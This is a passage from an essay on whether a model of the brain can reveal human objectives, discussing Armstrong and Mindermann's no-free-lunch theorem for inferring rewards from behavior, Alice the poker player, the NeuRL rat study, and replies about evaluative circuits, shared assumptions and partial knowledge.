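Chen and Macosko offer newer evidence from atlases of the mouse brain. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of cell types. We would expect this if the learning subsystem repeats one general design while the steering subsystem contains hundreds of special-purpose circuits. They also cite experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells produced thirst, itch or nausea in rodents.

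The stimulation experiments are stronger support than the variety of cells, which could also serve reflexes that have nothing to do with reward. One of Chen and Macosko's examples is swallowing, which requires dozens of muscles to contract in order. Their paper is also not entirely independent of Byrnes, whom they thank for the idea of the subsystems.

If Byrnes is right, a complete map of the steering subsystem would reveal much of what reward circuits signal, but it would not list what people pursue. Byrnes distinguishes innate drives from explicit goals, such as getting out of debt, which also depend on what a person has learned. For example, two people with the same drive for status might become a surgeon and a gang leader.

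### Any reward function fits any behavior

Perhaps we could skip the circuits and infer what people want from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. Their proof uses three objects:

- A **policy** π is what a person would do in every possible situation.
- A **reward function** R gives the value of each action in each situation.
- A **planner** p turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes.

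A planner p and a reward function R together explain a policy π if p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner makes this true. This theorem holds because one possible planner produces π whatever reward function it receives.

Suppose that Ana chooses tea over coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs that would explain her choice.

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Why it chooses tea |
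|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: always takes tea, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | It ignores the rewards |
| Greedy: takes the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea has the higher reward |
| Anti-greedy: takes the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Tea has the lower reward |

Under the first explanation, Ana wants nothing. Under the second, she wants to do exactly what she does, so she can never make a mistake. Under the third, she would rather have coffee and always does the opposite of what she wants. A friend might say that Ana prefers the taste of coffee, wants to sleep tonight, and overestimates how long caffeine will keep her awake.

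Watching Ana for longer would not rule out the three strange explanations. The theorem holds even if we know her entire policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise, and each pair would still match it.

Scientists usually deal with a surplus of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by K, the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. A few extra lines of code can run any planner on its reward function to get the policy. A few more can turn the policy into one of the degenerate pairs. So

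K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + a little ≤ K(any pair that explains π) + a little more.

The degenerate pairs are therefore always among the simplest. Simplicity also cannot distinguish the friend's explanation from its opposite, because reversing every reward and making the planner reverse them back gives the same behavior and adds only two minus signs.

The friend's explanation is probably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to state how large each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's Social Security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's mistakes would need many such details. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part but do not prove it. The result also requires a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the friend's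 explanation is just the digit 0.

Goals often make behavior much easier to describe. Saying that a commuter wants to reach her office quickly takes less space than listing her route for every combination of closed roads. The shortest program for her policy can save space in the same way, by calculating the quickest route to the office, but we can still call the whole program an indifferent planner and give it a reward function of zero. So we may find the program by preferring simplicity and still not know which part of it to call her goal.

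### What access to the brain adds

The theorem concerns behavior, and people who behave alike may have different algorithms. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house. Only one possible hand would beat her, but her opponent, Bob, has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. With one algorithm, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls because it is high. With another, she estimates it from Bob's confidence and calls because it is low, since she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by losing.

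An experimenter who could interfere with Alice's brain might find out whether her choice depended on the cards or on Bob's manner. This would be progress, because it would rule out one of the algorithms. But we also need to know what the signals inside the algorithm mean.

Suppose some signal in her brain is low when Bob looks confident, and she calls when the signal is low. If the signal represents her chance of winning, she wants to lose. If it represents the chance that Bob has the better hand, she thinks confident players are bluffing, and she wants to win. The wiring is the same in both cases, but the first interpretation gives her an odd desire and the second gives her an odd belief.

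In later writing, Armstrong separated three kinds of knowledge about an agent: how it behaves, what its internal parts are and how they connect, and what those parts mean, such as which hold beliefs and which hold preferences. Just as one gate can count as AND or OR, the same parts can fit many sets of labels. We can narrow down the labels by adding assumptions, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs.

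An experiment on Alice could also help. If the signal rises when we show her that Bob's cards are worthless, it probably represents her chance of winning. This inference assumes that her beliefs respond sensibly to what she sees. That assumption is very reasonable, but it is still normative because it relies on a standard of good reasoning.

Mineault and colleagues suggest that combining behavior with brain recordings could reduce inverse reinforcement learning's dependence on assumptions about rationality. Whether it does depends on how researchers combine the two. In *NeuRL*, Kalweit, Kalweit and colleagues (2022) studied rats that had to hold down a lever for 1.6 seconds, until they felt a vibration, and then release it within 0.6 seconds to get sugar water. They first inferred a reward function from when each rat let go, assuming the rat was close to optimal. They looked for a relationship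 between this reward and the activity of about 30 neurons only afterwards.

The inferred reward reproduced each rat's pattern of releases exactly, but the method can do this for any pattern. If a rat often let go too early, the method would assign a reward to letting go early. The recordings came too late in the analysis to correct this, but they were still useful for prediction. In new trials, the method predicted the exact moment of release 36 percent of the time for one rat and 44 percent for the other, compared with 21 and 34 percent for a network that predicted actions directly. These results are a good reason to use the method for decoding brain activity, but they don't show whether the rats were making mistakes.

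### The argument and three replies

The argument against reading human objectives off a model of the brain has four steps:

1. A model of the brain describes what a person does, the algorithm behind it, or the physical parts that carry it out.
2. Behavior alone is compatible with every reward function. The algorithm and the parts exclude some explanations, but leave open which signals are goals and which results are mistakes.
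3. Choosing among the remaining explanations requires a normative assumption.
4. So a model of the brain does not establish a person's objective unless we add such an assumption.

This would still be true of a perfect model. But models could be very informative once we add the assumption, and the replies concern how much we have to assume.

#### Evaluative circuits are real

Some brain circuits do seem to evaluate things, as the songbird's error signals and the cells that drive thirst suggest. If stimulating the thirst cells makes an animal drink, we can conclude that it is thirsty without an elaborate theory of rationality. This is a good reply if "objective" means what a reward circuit signals, but a weaker one for the other meanings. A smoker's reward system may respond strongly to nicotine while she is trying to quit, and recording that response more accurately would not make smoking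 her considered goal.

The reply is also less secure for ordinary choices than for thirst. Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the brain may not normally compute economic values, which would place all options on a single scale for comparison. Economists infer such values from choices. If Ana takes tea over coffee, coffee over water and tea over water, we can assign the drinks values of 3, 2 and 1. But a brain that had only learned which drink to take from each pair would make the same choices without containing those numbers. Hayden and Niv suggest that brains often learn what to do directly, and that brain activity that seems to represent value may have other explanations.

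The best evidence on the other side comes from an experiment that Sébastien Ballesta, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues published in 2020. They stimulated the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, while monkeys chose between juices. Weak currents made the monkeys choose as if an offered juice had become more valuable, and strong currents made their choices more erratic. These effects are hard to explain if the activity merely accompanies choice. The experiment is evidence that this region represents something like value when monkeys compare juices, but it does not show that people use the same scale to compare a job with a friendship. If they don't, some questions about how much a person values one thing relative to another may have no answer in the brain for a model to capture.

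#### People usually agree about each other's goals

If someone runs after a bus and misses it, everyone watching will think she wanted to catch it, and nobody will consider that she might have wanted to miss it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree in such judgments. They infer from this agreement that people share normative assumptions, because the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines.

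This agreement makes the problem much less alarming in practice. If nearly everyone shares an assumption, researchers can state it and build it into their methods. But people agree less in harder cases. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about choices between gambles where many people's intuitions conflict with a standard theory of rationality. People disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

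We could try asking people what they want. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites Armstrong and Mindermann's result as one difficulty with inferring rewards from demonstrations, and describes methods that learn from people's feedback instead. Feedback is often better evidence, but giving it is also behavior, so to learn from it we have to assume that people usually know what they want and say so.

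Asking people what they endorse on reflection can be unreliable, because their judgments of their own values can depend on the order of the questions. Suppose a woman approves of giving up soda if we have just asked about her health, but approves of drinking it if we have just asked about her pleasures. A good enough model of her brain could predict both answers, but we could not use it to determine which conversation was the better way to find out what she really values.

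#### Partial knowledge may be enough

We rarely need to know everything a person wants. If Ana is visiting this evening, her host should offer tea whether she likes the taste or worries that coffee would keep her awake. The difference matters only at other times. At breakfast, she might prefer coffee if her only concern was sleep.

A modest assumption can also rule out the strangest explanations. If we assume that people get what they want more often than they would by chance, we can rule out the anti-greedy planner, because it always gets the worst result. We can also rule out the indifferent planner if its reward function is zero, since nothing it does can be better than chance. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions like this will let researchers infer the rest from enough data.

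The greedy planner gets the best possible result every time, so we can't exclude it unless we allow that people sometimes act on false beliefs. Brain recordings could then help show what someone wanted. Suppose Ana has a choice of tea or coffee. She picks up the tea, tastes it, and her brain responds as it does when a drink is not what she expected. She probably meant to take the coffee. Normally we could just ask her, but for a patient who can't speak or point, such a recording might be the best evidence of which drink to bring next time.
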